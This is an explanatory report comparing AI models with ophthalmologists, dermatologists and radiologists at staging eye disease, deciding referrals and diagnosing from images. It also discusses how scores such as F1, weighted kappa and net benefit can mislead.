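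The ratings are uncertain. Each senior rated the reports for 14 of the scans, so only one person judged each report. The blinding was probably imperfect too, since GPT-4o's reports were longer than the others even after the researchers asked it to stay under 120 words. In another round described in the preprint, with LLaVA-Med in GPT-4o's place, the seniors rated 22 of RetinaVLM-Specialist's 28 reports correct and 23 of the juniors'. The juniors led by one report in that round and by seven in the round with GPT-4o, which suggests that the study can't show how close RetinaVLM-Specialist came to them. The uncertainty matters little for GPT-4o, which had only four reports rated correct.

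### The juniors helped to write the answer key

The juniors' staging score is also hard to interpret because their own grades, unlike the models', helped set the labels they were scored against. When the two juniors who graded a scan agreed, their answer became the label, so both were marked correct. When they disagreed and the panel chose one of their answers, the junior who gave it was marked correct. If the juniors' score is the average over the two graders of each scan, a pair who disagreed on every scan would still score 50%, as long as the panel always chose one of their answers.

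On the same assumption, we can estimate that the two junior ophthalmologists gave different stages to between 22% and 44% of the scans. The upper figure applies if the panel always backed one of them when they disagreed. A score of 78% then means that they agreed on 56% of the scans and earned half marks on the other 44%. The lower figure applies if the panel always rejected both answers when they disagreed, because they must then have agreed on 78%.

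A junior who hadn't helped with the labeling would probably have scored lower, and the gap to RetinaVLM-Specialist might have been much smaller. But labeling doesn't explain why GPT-4o scored 30 points below another model, since neither model had labeled anything.

RetinaVLM-Specialist had a smaller advantage of its own. Two of the six juniors who labeled the test scans had also written the reports it was trained on, and its training scans came from the same hospital and make of scanner as the test scans. It may therefore have picked up local habits that GPT-4o could not have learned.

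Some of RetinaVLM's errors were disagreements about definitions. It was trained on British definitions of the signs and stages, but some of the ophthalmologists who tested it worked in Austria and used different ones. For example, it was less likely than they were to reclassify an eye from intermediate to inactive wet AMD when scar-like tissue appeared. A model trained on the Austrian definitions might have been marked wrong less often on the same scans without being any better at reading them.

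Researchers can also avoid disputed labels by leaving out the disputed cases. In *Diagnostic Performance of ChatGPT-4o in Classifying Idiopathic Epiretinal Membrane*, Sato and Kuramoto (2025) had two ophthalmologists sort OCT scans of epiretinal membrane, a thin film that grows on the retina, into four stages. They excluded the eyes on which the two disagreed and analyzed 250 of the 272. This makes the labels more trustworthy but removes the hardest cases, so a model's score on the rest will be too high for everyday practice. The AMD study kept its disputed scans, which made its test harder and more realistic.

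### What is known about newer models

Outside researchers could not freely download the AMD scans to test a newer model. The Vienna Reading Center holds the scans and planned to release them after the larger clinical study they came from ended in 2026. Until then, Holland and colleagues offered only a minimal dataset on request.

The nearest evidence is OCT-Bench, a test of 10,076 multiple-choice questions about 4,137 OCT images from public collections. Fu, Deng and colleagues (2026) gave it to 20 models in *Can Multimodal Large Language Models Understand OCT?* Each question had four options, so guessing would score 25%. GPT-5.4-mini scored highest, at 62.0%, followed by Gemini 2.5 Flash at 60.5%.

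The questions fell into three groups. GPT-5.4-mini scored 75.8% on what is visible (such as the position and brightness of structures), 60.0% on naming the anatomy and abnormalities, and 38.5% on disease assessment, treatment and prognosis. The best score on the third group was 42.9%, from Hulu-Med-32B, a broad medical model. GPT-4o had shown a similar weakness on the AMD scans, where it detected that something was badly wrong but could not identify the stage.

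OCT-Bench can't replace the AMD test, however. GPT-4o wrote the questions from existing labels and medical guidelines, and some of its mistakes may have survived the experts' review. The main results include no doctors, so we can't tell whether 38.5% is far below a specialist's score or whether specialists would also find the questions hard. Most of the general-purpose models were small or fast versions. The results make it unlikely that the problem had disappeared from such models by mid-2026, but they don't show how the largest models would stage Mrs. Webb's scan.

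### How to score a stage

In the AMD study, micro F1 equals plain accuracy for RetinaVLM-Specialist, which named one stage for every scan, so its 0.63 means about 174 correct scans out of 276. The foundation models and RetinaVLM-Base often named no stage at all, and the equality then breaks down. Holland and colleagues counted an invalid answer as a miss for the true stage, but it could not also count as a false alarm for another stage, as an ordinary mistake does. For *N* scans, of which a model gets *c* right and leaves *v* without a valid answer, the score is:

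F1 = 2*c* / (2*N* − *v*)

A model that gets 30 of 100 scans right and gives no valid answer for 40 has an accuracy of 0.30 but a micro F1 of 0.375. The rule therefore gives models that fail to answer a slightly higher score than accuracy would.

A bigger problem is that accuracy and micro F1 treat all wrong stages alike. Researchers who work with ordered stages therefore often report quadratic weighted kappa, which, as *From Pixels to Explanations* (2026) explains, penalizes large differences between two grades more strongly than small ones. To compute it, number the stages in order and apply this formula:

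κ = 1 − [Σ (*i* − *j*)² *O*(*i*, *j*)] / [Σ (*i* − *j*)² *E*(*i*, *j*)]

Here *O*(*i*, *j*) is the number of scans truly in stage *i* that the model placed in stage *j*. *E*(*i*, *j*) is the number expected by chance, which is the number of scans truly in stage *i* times the number the model placed in stage *j*, divided by the total number of scans. Both sums run over all pairs of stages. A mistake of one stage has a weight of 1, two stages a weight of 4, and five stages a weight of 25. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0.

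Suppose three invented models each stage 60 scans, ten from each of the six AMD stages, and each gets 50 right. They differ only in their ten mistakes:

| | The ten mistakes | Accuracy | Weighted kappa | Active wet eyes missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 5 healthy eyes called early, 5 early eyes called healthy | 83% | 0.97 | 0 of 10 |
| Model B | 5 healthy eyes called active wet, 5 active wet eyes called healthy | 83% | 0.29 | 5 of 10 |
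| Model C | 5 inactive wet eyes called active, 5 active wet eyes called inactive | 83% | 0.97 | 5 of 10 |

In all three cases the bottom sum in the formula is 350. Model A's ten mistakes are each one stage off, so the top sum is 10 and kappa is 1 − 10/350, or 0.97. Model B's ten mistakes are each five stages off, so the top sum is 250 and kappa is 0.29. The two models have the same accuracy, but weighted kappa distinguishes the one whose mistakes hardly matter from the one that sends home half the patients who need urgent injections.

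But Model C gets the same excellent weighted kappa score as Model A, even though it misses as many active wet eyes as Model B does. Active and inactive wet AMD are next to each other on the list, so confusing them counts as a small mistake, although only active wet AMD needs prompt treatment.

This happens because the stages of AMD are only partly ordered. Healthy, early and intermediate form a sequence, but the disease can then become late dry or late wet, and one eye can have both. An eye doesn't have to pass through one to reach the other. The study lists late dry before late wet because signs of wet disease override signs of dry disease when an eye has both. The two steps between "late dry" and "late wet (active)" in that list therefore don't measure anything in the patient.

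Readers need a confusion matrix alongside any summary score. This table shows how many scans of each true stage the model assigned to each stage. We know that some of GPT-4o's errors were dangerous because Holland and colleagues published these matrices.

Weighted kappa can also make a mediocre model look good. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Periodontology*, a 2026 study, compared OpenAI models with consensus diagnoses of periodontitis, a gum disease that destroys the bone around the teeth. The smaller model, o4-mini, chose the right stage in only 68.5% of cases, yet its weighted kappa was 0.80 because nearly all its mistakes were one stage off.

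GPT-5.2 did much better. It matched the consensus in 46 of 52 cases (88.5%), was never more than one stage off, and had a weighted kappa of 0.92. But these figures exclude five of the study's 57 cases. With all 57 included, its agreement falls to 80.7%, slightly below the older o3's 82.5%.

These results are far better than GPT-4o's on AMD, but they are weak evidence that newer models can stage a disease from an image. Dentists stage periodontitis largely from measurements, such as how far the gum has come away from the tooth and how many teeth the patient has lost. Once someone has taken those measurements, much of the remaining work is applying written rules, which language models do well.

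### Does the pattern hold for diabetic retinopathy?

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the blood vessels of the retina caused by diabetes. Doctors usually grade it from a color photograph of the back of the eye. The international scale has five grades, which *Latent Ordinal Evidence, Misaligned Outputs* (2026) sets out in the instructions it gives to models:

- Grade 0: no signs of diabetic damage.
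- Grade 1 (mild): only microaneurysms, which are tiny bulges in the vessels.
- Grade 2 (moderate).
- Grade 3 (severe).
- Grade 4 (proliferative): new vessels have grown.

These grades form a clearer sequence than the stages of AMD, so weighted kappa suits them better. But *One Scale, Four Texts* (2026) reports gaps and overlaps in published grading schemes. *Grading Diabetic Retinopathy Using Comparative Assessment* (Al-Roubaie, 2026) notes that graders also disagree with one another and with their own earlier grades, especially when they are less experienced or the signs are subtle.

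An early study also found that a general-purpose model was better at noticing disease than identifying it. In *Can off-the-shelf visual large language models detect and diagnose ocular diseases*, Srinivasan, Ji and colleagues (2025) showed 44 retinal photographs to chatbots available in October 2023. GPT-4V, the predecessor of GPT-4o, recognized 33 of the 34 diseased eyes as abnormal, but it also called five of the ten healthy eyes abnormal. Three ophthalmologists judged its descriptions of those 33 diseased eyes and rated only seven good. It recognized all six eyes with diabetic retinopathy as abnormal but gave a good description of just one. The researchers did not ask the chatbots to grade disease severity, and the models they tested are now several generations old.

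A newer study, *VOLMO* (Qin, Chung and colleagues, 2026), did test grading. The researchers trained a small vision-language model on eye images and text, then compared it with other models, including the broad medical models LLaVA-Med and MedGemma. In detecting whether a disease or sign was present, VOLMO averaged an F1 score of 87.4% across 12 conditions, against 61.8% for the larger version of MedGemma. In grading the severity of diabetic retinopathy, VOLMO still did best of the models tested, but its F1 score was only 46.8%.

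Some of that drop is expected, because choosing among several grades is harder than answering yes or no. Even so, a model trained for eye disease had an F1 score below 50% on one of the most widely used scales in ophthalmology. Staging is harder for some diseases than others, though. The same model scored 92.6% on the severity of macular holes, which are breaks in the center of the retina.

Training on this one scale can raise scores a lot. *Diabetic Retinopathy Grading with CLIP-based Ranking-Aware Adaptation* (Cho, 2026) tested CLIP, an older general model that matches images to captions. CLIP graded 55% of photographs correctly without further training, and 93% after training on the five grades and their order.

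The 55% may be little better than always giving the most common grade, because the grades were unevenly represented in the photographs. The 93% was measured on photographs from the same two public collections that Cho used for training, and a model often does worse on images from a new clinic. Results for CLIP also can't be assumed to hold for GPT or Gemini, which are far larger and can reason about images.

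The AMD pattern therefore holds in part for retinopathy. Models are again much better at detecting disease than at staging it, and training on eye images helps. But neither Qin and colleagues nor Cho tested a leading commercial model, and neither study's grading results include specialists' scores on the same photographs. So we can't tell from these studies whether the best general-purpose models of 2026 still trail ophthalmologists at this task, or by how much.

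## Can they decide who should be referred?

On scans from patients with suspected wet AMD, GPT-4o's referral decisions were barely better than calling every patient urgent. It also staged only a third of the scans in the staging test correctly, but referral could have been easier, because a model can get the stage wrong and still send the patient to the right place. For example, under the rules of the hospital that supplied the staging scans, a patient with late dry AMD gets a routine appointment even if the model mistakes it for intermediate AMD.

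As with staging, nobody seems to have repeated this experiment on GPT-4o's successors. More recent evidence on referral comes from other parts of medicine. A dermatologist gave photographs of skin lesions to GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 in October 2026, and a software company scores current models on written summaries of invented patients.

### The patients and the hospital's rules

Holland and colleagues collected scans from 95 patients who came to the Southampton Eye Unit for urgent care in 2023, most of them sent by opticians. None had started treatment for AMD. Most had no AMD, intermediate AMD or only small signs of the active wet form, whereas many patients in the staging test had already received injections and had inactive wet AMD.

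Two junior ophthalmologists reviewed the full three-dimensional scans of both eyes and independently assigned each patient one of three levels of urgency. Two senior colleagues settled the disagreements. In the final labels, 29 patients needed an urgent appointment, 41 needed a routine one and 25 did not need one.

The models received the hospital's own referral rules in the prompt:

- If the scan shows any fluid within or under the retina, or any cyst, a specialist must see the patient within two weeks.
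- If it shows no fluid or cysts but does show signs of AMD, such as drusen or loss of the pigment layer, the patient gets a routine appointment within 18 weeks.
- If the retina is healthy, the clinic does not need to see the patient.

The prompt asked each model to describe the scan first and then choose a level. Under these rules, a model that can tell whether a scan shows fluid should identify the urgent group correctly, even if it gets the stage wrong.

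Referral rules vary from place to place, however. Southampton gives people with early AMD a routine appointment even if they have no symptoms, so a model that followed Southampton's rules perfectly would refer too many patients to a clinic that follows NICE guidance.

### Most models did worse than calling everyone urgent

The full results are in the preprint by Holland and colleagues. The row for calling everyone urgent is calculated from the number of patients in each group.

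| | F1 score for urgent referral | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Junior ophthalmologists | 0.78 | 0.64–0.89 |
| RetinaVLM-Specialist | 0.67 | 0.52–0.79 |
| GPT-4o | 0.50 | 0.36–0.62 |
| Calling everyone urgent | 0.47 | |
| LLaVA-Med | 0.39 | 0.23–0.53 |
| RETFound classifier | 0.37 | 0.16–0.56 |
| RetinaVLM-Base | 0.26 | 0.10–0.43 |
| Med-Flamingo | 0.00 | 0.00–0.00 |

Calling all 95 patients urgent would catch all 29 who need urgent referral but raise 66 false alarms, giving an F1 score of 0.47 (58/124). Four of the six models scored lower. GPT-4o scored slightly higher, but the difference was far smaller than the margin of error on its score.

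GPT-4o rarely put anyone in the middle group, and it recommended referral for 10 of the 25 patients who did not need it. This fits its tendency in the staging test to describe fluid that wasn't there, because Southampton's rules require an urgent appointment for any patient with fluid. Its F1 score was 0.50, so if it caught 23 of the 29 urgent patients, as RetinaVLM-Specialist did, it must also have wrongly marked about 40 others as urgent.

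For RetinaVLM-Specialist and the ophthalmologists, the published rates are enough to work out the counts, and the counts reproduce the published F1 scores:

| | Urgent patients caught (of 29) | False alarms (of 66) | False discovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opticians | 29 | 66 | 69.5% |
| RetinaVLM-Specialist | 23 | 17 | 42.5% |
| Junior ophthalmologists | 20 | 2 | 9.1% |

The opticians' rate is typical for this hospital. An earlier internal audit found that 74.2% of referrals to the clinic were for patients without treatable AMD. These referrals take up time that the clinic needs for patients it can treat.

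All 17 of RetinaVLM-Specialist's false alarms involved patients who needed a routine appointment. In most of its errors, the model described the scan accurately but then didn't follow the rules. It would write that there was no fluid and still recommend an appointment within two weeks. A short program that read the report and applied the fluid rule might have removed many of these false alarms, though the researchers didn't try this.

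The RETFound classifier had tied with RetinaVLM-Specialist at staging but scored 0.37 on referral. Holland and colleagues attribute the drop to the change in patients. Many of the urgent cases had small pockets of fluid above an intact pigment layer, and the classifier's training scans included no such cases. RetinaVLM-Specialist learned from the same hospital's scans, but it also had the written rules to follow.

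### What the ophthalmologists' nine misses mean

RetinaVLM-Specialist missed three fewer urgent patients than the junior ophthalmologists did. Some of this difference may reflect the juniors' policy of not referring patients for fluid caused by mechanical pulling on the retina, whereas the model's prompt required referral for fluid from any cause.

The labels are also uncertain. As in the staging test, the juniors' answers helped to set the labels, so a junior's answer could count as wrong only if the other junior disagreed. Nine misses therefore mean the two disagreed on at least nine of the 29 urgent patients. If the seniors had ruled the other way on a few of those patients, the model's extra catches could have counted as false alarms.

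The two versions of the study also leave some doubt about the gap between the model and the juniors. The published abstract calls their performance comparable, but the preprint's table reports a highly significant difference, with a McNemar test statistic of 39.9. That figure cannot come from urgent-or-not decisions on 95 patients, because the model got 23 of those decisions wrong and the statistic can't be larger than that number. The test may have covered all three levels of urgency, or counted each patient once for each junior. Either way, we can't tell from it whether the model was worse at finding urgent patients.

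### What the sample leaves out

Holland and colleagues conclude that RetinaVLM-Specialist surpasses opticians at referral, but their sample can't support this because it contains only patients whom opticians had already referred. If an optician had overlooked the fluid in a patient's scan and sent her home, she would not be among the 95 patients in the sample. The opticians' sensitivity of 100% and specificity of zero therefore result from how the researchers chose the patients.

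To compare the model with opticians, a study would need scans from everyone the opticians examined, including those they sent home, and a way to find out later which of them had wet AMD. The present study tests only whether a model could sort the referrals once they arrive at the hospital. That would still be useful, since RetinaVLM-Specialist would have cut the unneeded urgent appointments from 66 to 17, but six patients who needed an urgent appointment would have had to wait.

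The model also had help from the ophthalmologists. It can read only one slice of a scan, so after judging each patient, they picked the slice that best supported their judgment. For a patient with fluid, this was presumably one that showed it. In practice, someone or something would first have to search the whole stack for the fluid, which is a large part of the job when the pocket is small. But the ophthalmologists could use every slice and both of the patient's eyes, so the model had less information than they did. A trial on unselected scans might show a larger or a smaller gap.

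### How many false alarms is one patient worth?

The ophthalmologists have the highest F1 score, but the score weights a missed patient and a false alarm equally. A missed patient may permanently lose sight, while a false alarm uses up an appointment and causes some worry. A clinic with spare appointments could reasonably prefer the model, or even the opticians.

Net benefit makes this preference explicit. Let *p* be the lowest risk of active wet AMD at which a clinic would still give someone an urgent appointment. As with guessing on an exam, the expected gain and the expected harm are equal at that threshold, so the harm from a false alarm is *p*/(1 − *p*) times the gain from catching a true case. If each true case caught counts as 1, then for *n* patients with TP true positives and FP false positives:

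Net benefit = TP/*n* − (FP/*n*) × *p*/(1 − *p*)

A clinic that refers anyone whose risk is at least 10% accepts up to nine false alarms for each patient it catches, since 0.1/0.9 is 1/9. Giving nobody an urgent appointment has a net benefit of zero, so a method with a negative net benefit is worse than doing nothing.

The next table shows the net benefit per 100 patients, which we can read as the number of urgent patients caught minus a penalty for false alarms. Holland and colleagues don't report these figures, which are calculated from the published counts.

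| Lowest risk at which the clinic refers | False alarms it accepts per patient caught | Everyone urgent | RetinaVLM-Specialist | Junior ophthalmologists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 26.9 | 23.3 | 20.9 |
| 15% | 5.7 | 18.3 | 21.1 | 20.7 |
| 30% | 2.3 | 0.8 | 16.5 | 20.2 |

Each method has the highest net benefit in one row, and the order changes where two methods' net benefits are equal. Calling everyone urgent catches six more patients than the model does but raises 49 more false alarms, so their net benefits are equal when *p*/(1 − *p*) is 6/49, or *p* is about 11%. The model catches three more patients than the ophthalmologists but raises 15 more false alarms, so theirs are equal when *p*/(1 − *p*) is 3/15, or *p* is about 17%.

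A clinic that would accept more than about eight false alarms for each patient caught should therefore see everyone urgently. One that would accept between five and eight should use the model, and one that would accept fewer than five should rely on the ophthalmologists. GPT-4o is not the best choice at any threshold, under any counts that fit both its F1 score and its ten low-risk referrals.

If the model had caught 22 urgent patients instead of 23, it would not come first at any threshold. The study had only 29 urgent patients, so a difference of one could easily be luck. The ophthalmologists' lead at higher thresholds is more secure because it comes from a difference of 15 false alarms.

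The formula also counts all missed patients alike, although one who gets a routine appointment is better off than one whom the clinic never sees. It leaves out the ophthalmologists' time, and if they had plenty of that, the hospital would have less need of a model. It also doesn't determine the right value of *p*, which depends on how much sight patients lose by waiting and on how many other patients each false alarm delays.

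### The same model in a screening program

In the Southampton sample, 31% of patients needed urgent care. That share would be far lower if an optician used the model on everyone over 60 who came in for an eye test.

RetinaVLM-Specialist caught 79% of the urgent patients and raised a false alarm for 26% of the others. If those rates held for 10,000 people, 1% of whom had active wet AMD, the model would catch 79 of the 100 with the disease and raise about 2,550 false alarms among the other 9,900. Only 3% of its urgent calls would be right, compared with 57.5% in the study. At the junior ophthalmologists' error rates, there would be 69 correct urgent calls and 300 false alarms, so 19% of the urgent calls would be right.

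A method's net benefit is negative when *p* is higher than the share of its urgent calls that are correct. For a clinic with a *p* of 15%, the model was worth using at the hospital, but in the screening program the clinic would do better to ignore the model's urgent calls.

The 3% is probably too low, though, because the false-alarm rate depends on the patients. The model raised its 17 false alarms among the 41 patients with moderate signs of disease and none among the 25 who didn't need to come. A screening program would see mostly healthy eyes. If 1,000 of the 10,000 people had moderate signs and 8,900 had healthy eyes, the same rates would give about 415 false alarms, and 16% of the urgent calls would be right. But 25 patients are too few to show that the model never raises a false alarm over healthy eyes. A model that did so for 11% of people with healthy eyes would still have a one-in-twenty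 chance of making no mistakes on 25 of them. At that rate, only about 5% of its urgent calls in the screening program would be right.

These figures span a fivefold range that the study can't narrow. Narrowing it would require a test on people who come in for routine eye examinations.

### Newer models and skin lesions

Dermatologists face a similar decision when a patient has a worrying mole, because they must choose whether to discharge the patient or arrange a biopsy, treatment or follow-up. Stanciuc (2026), in *NHS South East rolls out skin cancer AI that discharges patients alone*, reports that 18 NHS trusts in England now use an AI called DERM, which can discharge patients with harmless lesions without a dermatologist. DERM is a dedicated skin-cancer product, so its use is not evidence that a general-purpose model could do the same.

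Lynch (2026), in *A 10-year-old CNN outperforms frontier LLMs for skin cancer diagnosis*, tested whether two of the most capable models available that October, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, could decide who should be referred. Lynch, a dermatologist, drew 200 lesions at random from MILK10k, a public collection that pairs an ordinary close-up of each lesion with a dermoscopic image, taken through the illuminated magnifying lens that dermatologists use.

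A biopsy had confirmed the diagnosis of every lesion. Half needed treatment or follow-up: 30 melanomas, 25 basal cell carcinomas, 25 squamous cell carcinomas and 20 actinic keratoses, which are patches of sun damage that can turn into cancer. The other half were safe to discharge: 50 moles and 50 seborrheic keratoses, which are harmless warty growths.

The two models received both pictures and no other information. They had to choose the most likely of the six diagnoses (or "unsure"), give a second choice and a confidence level, and indicate whether the patient could safely be discharged without treatment, biopsy or follow-up.

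For comparison, Lynch took Inception v3, an image-recognition network that Google published in 2015, and fine-tuned it for about 20 minutes on 68,011 skin images. The result is a single-task classifier small enough to run in a phone's browser. This is how often each one's first choice was right:

| True diagnosis | Lesions | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 | Fine-tuned network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
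| Melanoma | 30 | 8 | 11 | 13 |
| Basal cell carcinoma | 25 | 25 | 18 | 24 |
| Squamous cell carcinoma | 25 | 12 | 5 | 16 |
| Actinic keratosis | 20 | 10 | 12 | 9 |
| Mole | 50 | 16 | 33 | 37 |
| Seborrheic keratosis | 50 | 13 | 6 | 26 |
| All | 200 | 84 (42%) | 85 (42%) | 125 (62%) |

A network from 2015 beat both of the newest models by 20 points. It still led when either the first or second choice counted as correct, scoring 173 of 200, compared with 134 for GPT-6 Astra and 138 for Claude Fable 5.1.

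GPT-6 Astra identified all 25 basal cell carcinomas, but its perfect score is less impressive because it also gave that diagnosis to 50 other lesions. Claude Fable 5.1 also overdiagnosed actinic keratosis, naming it 53 times when only 20 lesions had it.

### From the wrong diagnosis to the wrong decision

In one case, the two newest models missed an early invasive melanoma on a patient's ear. Both called it a seborrheic keratosis and said that the patient could be discharged, which would have been dangerous. The old network recognized the melanoma.

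The diagnosis scores are a poor guide to how safe each model's decisions would be, because they count every wrong diagnosis equally. Confusing a mole with a seborrheic keratosis harms nobody, since both are safe to discharge. A patient whose melanoma is mistaken for a basal cell carcinoma stays under care, though perhaps with less urgency, because basal cell carcinoma rarely spreads. Mistaking a melanoma for a mole is more dangerous, because the patient would be discharged with an untreated cancer.

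By this standard, the old network looks worse on melanoma than its score suggests. It got 17 melanomas wrong and labelled 14 of those as harmless, eight as moles and six as seborrheic keratoses. GPT-6 Astra got 22 wrong but labelled 14 of those as basal cell carcinoma, another cancer, so it labelled at most eight as harmless. A clinic that discharged patients based only on the first-choice diagnosis would send home 14 of the 30 people with melanoma if it used the network, and at most eight if it used GPT-6 Astra.

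GPT-6 Astra would achieve this partly by flagging more lesions. Of the 50 lesions it wrongly called basal cell carcinoma, at least 13 must have been harmless, because there were not enough other cancers and actinic keratoses to account for all 50. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on the threshold, as it did for AMD.

These figures are inferred from the diagnoses, and the models' actual decisions can differ from them. Lynch asked the two language models directly about discharge and set a separate threshold for the network. On one seborrheic keratosis, all three got the diagnosis wrong but would have kept the patient under care unnecessarily.

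The test has other limits:

- No dermatologists judged the same pictures, so it says nothing about the gap between models and specialists. A score of 42% could be far below a dermatologist's or fairly close to it.
- Every harmless lesion had worried someone enough to order a biopsy. These are harder than the moles that most patients bring to a doctor.
- The models had no medical history. A clinician would ask how long the lesion had been there and whether it had changed.
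- The network's training images came from the archive that released MILK10k. Lynch removed the test lesions and every other picture of the same lesions or patients, but the network could still have benefited from familiar cameras and clinics.
- It is one clinician's report on a website. With only 30 melanomas, the difference between eight, 11 and 13 correct answers could be chance, though the overall gap of 20 points is too large for that.

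Differences in training data can explain both the old network's success and the RETFound classifier's failure on AMD referrals. Lynch's network learned from tens of thousands of skin images much like the ones in its test. The RETFound classifier learned its referral categories from 330 scans that did not include the kind of eye it was later tested on. A classifier that needs little compute can beat a frontier model when its training images resemble the patients it is used on, but it can do worse than labelling every patient urgent when they don't.

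Single-specialty models have the same trade-off between misses and false alarms. PanDerm, the skin-disease model, cleared 94% of harmless lesions, compared with 65% for physicians, but expert dermatologists caught the most cancers, according to The ASCO Post's *Expert dermatologists outperform AI foundation models in real world skin cancer diagnosis*.

### A benchmark that puts a price on each mistake

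Most tests leave readers to weigh misses against false alarms, but Cortico Health Technologies' *MedSafe-Dx Leaderboard* builds the weights into its score. It covers 900 synthetic patients, 640 with a serious condition and 260 without. A model reads a summary of what the patient told a family doctor, with no images, and decides whether the patient needs prompt attention.

The penalty is seven points for missing a serious case, and one point for flagging a harmless case or mistaking one serious condition for another. Serious and harmless cases have equal total weight, however many there are of each.

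If missing an urgent patient counts as seven times as bad as making an unnecessary urgent referral, the threshold *p* for calculating net benefit is 1/8, or 12.5%. At that threshold, the AMD figures would put RetinaVLM-Specialist slightly ahead, with a net benefit of 21.7 per 100 patients, compared with 20.8 for the junior ophthalmologists and 20.6 for calling everyone urgent. Another benchmark could just as reasonably use a ratio of three to one, which would put the ophthalmologists ahead.

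The MedSafe-Dx scale is also easier to interpret than the AMD results, where readers have to work out for themselves that a model with no skill can score 0.47. On MedSafe-Dx, a perfect model scores 100, and a model that flags every patient as a possible heart attack scores zero. A model that flags everyone but always names the right danger would score 42.7. Claude Opus 5.5 has the highest score, 73.5, but its lead over Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.1 Pro is too small to mean much. The leading models miss fewer than 10% of patients with serious conditions and flag between 20% and 40% of those with harmless ones.

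Current general-purpose models can therefore do much better than referring everyone when they are given the findings as text. GPT-6 Astra is among the best models on this test, yet it correctly diagnosed only 42% of the skin lesions in Lynch's study. The two tests differ in too many ways to measure how much worse the models do with images than with text, but the contrast is what we would expect if they weigh findings well but struggle to identify them in images.

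Weighting serious and harmless cases equally makes the models look better than they are, in the same way the Southampton sample did. In an ordinary family practice, perhaps 2% of patients have something serious. Among 1,000 such patients, a model that missed 5% of the serious cases and flagged 30% of the harmless ones would correctly flag 19 people and wrongly flag 294.

The scores warrant caution. Cortico Health Technologies makes clinical software, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, two of the models under test, wrote the literature reference used for scoring, and Claude Opus 5.5 helped to code the rules. The developers disclose all this. They also report a serious flaw in an earlier version of the benchmark, which took the severity of each case from the dataset that supplied the patients. That dataset gives everyone with the same condition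 the same severity. When the developers used the medical literature to check the answers this version had marked as mistakes, they judged about two-thirds of them to be safe.

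## How do models compare with specialists at diagnosis, and is the gap closing?

General-purpose models have quickly narrowed the gap with radiologists at naming a disease from an image. The best may now be right almost as often, but they still do worse when the scoring penalizes confident mistakes. Models trained on one specialty perform closer to specialists. One scored within two points of the most experienced dermatologists, and another beat 23 of 26 radiologists on abdominal scans.

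Naming a disease is a more open-ended task than staging or referral. Holland and colleagues' models chose from six stages or three levels of urgency, while a radiologist looking at an unfamiliar scan may have to consider hundreds of diagnoses. In radiology, one team has also repeated its test on newer models, which has not happened in AMD staging.

### Fifty hard cases

*Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025), from the CRASH Lab at Ashoka University in India, compared five leading models with radiologists and trainees. The lab asked colleagues at several institutions for difficult cases, and two radiologists chose 50. Each case had to have one clear diagnosis that a reader could reach from the image alone. The set contains 24 CT images, 13 MRI images and 13 X-rays, and the lab has kept it private so that developers can't train on it.

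Readers had to name the single most specific diagnosis, and the models were told not to explain their answers or express doubt. An exact answer earned one point and a partly correct one half a point. Four radiologists and four trainees took the test, and each model took it three times in August 2025.

| | Score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 83% | 75–90% |
| Trainees | 45% | 39–52% |
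| GPT-5 | 30% | 20–42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29% | 19–39% |
| OpenAI o3 | 23% | 14–33% |
| Grok-4 | 12% | 6–19% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 1% | 0–3% |

GPT-5 scored 66% on five-option journal questions that clinicians thought nobody could answer without the image. It scored less than half that on questions without options, though these also used different cases. Letting it reason for longer made little difference.

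The scores don't measure how often the models would be wrong about ordinary scans, because the researchers looked for cases that separate novices from experts. The selection may also favor the radiologists, because it included only cases where radiologists knew the answer and could reach it from the image. This leaves out diseases that they tend to overlook.

### Gemini 3 Pro and the trainees

In November 2025, the lab gave the same 50 cases and prompt to Google's new model, Gemini 3.0 Pro. *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025) reports that the model scored 51% in a single run through Google's website and averaged 57% in three further runs through the API with more reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Pro had scored 29% in August, so Google's score almost doubled in less than four months.

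In one of the cases, an acute appendicitis, GPT-5's reasoning had alternated between two types of intussusception, in which one piece of bowel slides into another, then moved to Crohn's disease and ended with a diagnosis of intussusception. Gemini 3 Pro located the appendix, described its swollen wall and the inflamed fat around it, ruled out five similar conditions and gave the right diagnosis.

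The claim that Gemini 3 Pro had overtaken the trainees is less secure. In the original paper, the trainees scored 57% on CT, 58% on MRI and 53% on X-rays. Their overall score can't be lower than the lowest of these, yet the paper gives it as 45%. Weighted by the number of cases, the three figures average 56%. The models' overall scores do match their breakdowns, so the problem seems to lie in the human figures. (The radiologists' breakdown implies about 87%, against the reported 83%.)

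If the trainees scored 45%, Gemini 3 Pro was ahead of them in every run. If they scored 56%, it was five points behind them in the website run and about level in the others. Gemini 3 Pro was at least 26 points behind the radiologists on either reading.

### One picture or a whole scan

Each RadLE case is a single image, so for CT and MRI someone has already searched the full scan for the right slice, as the ophthalmologists did in the AMD referral test.

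*RadM-Bench* gives an idea of how much it helps models when a radiologist chooses the images. *A Bilingual Benchmark for Evaluating Diagnostic Performance of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) tested models on each of 360 routine cases twice, once with the patient's history and a few key images chosen by a radiologist, and once with the history and the complete scan as a video or a long series of frames. All eight models that could process the scans at the full frame rate did worse with the complete scan than with the chosen images, by between 5% and 31%.

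The models diagnosed less accurately from whole scans than from chosen images, presumably because most of the slices showed nothing relevant. The ten models in the study date from 2024 and early 2025, and none averaged 50% even on the chosen images. Newer models may handle whole scans better, but we can't tell from their scores on single images.

### Scoring confidence

The lab's second version, RadLE 2.0, has 200 cases and lets readers answer "I don't know." According to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, 16 models had to rate their confidence in every answer from 0 to 4. A high-confidence answer earns full points if it is correct and loses the same number if it is wrong, while "I don't know" scores zero.

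A panel of radiologists scored 988.7 out of 2,000 and the best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 758, according to findings covered in Renascence's *AI Radiology Confidence Calibration* (2026) on July 20, 2026. The lab plans to add newer models, but no later scores seem to have appeared.

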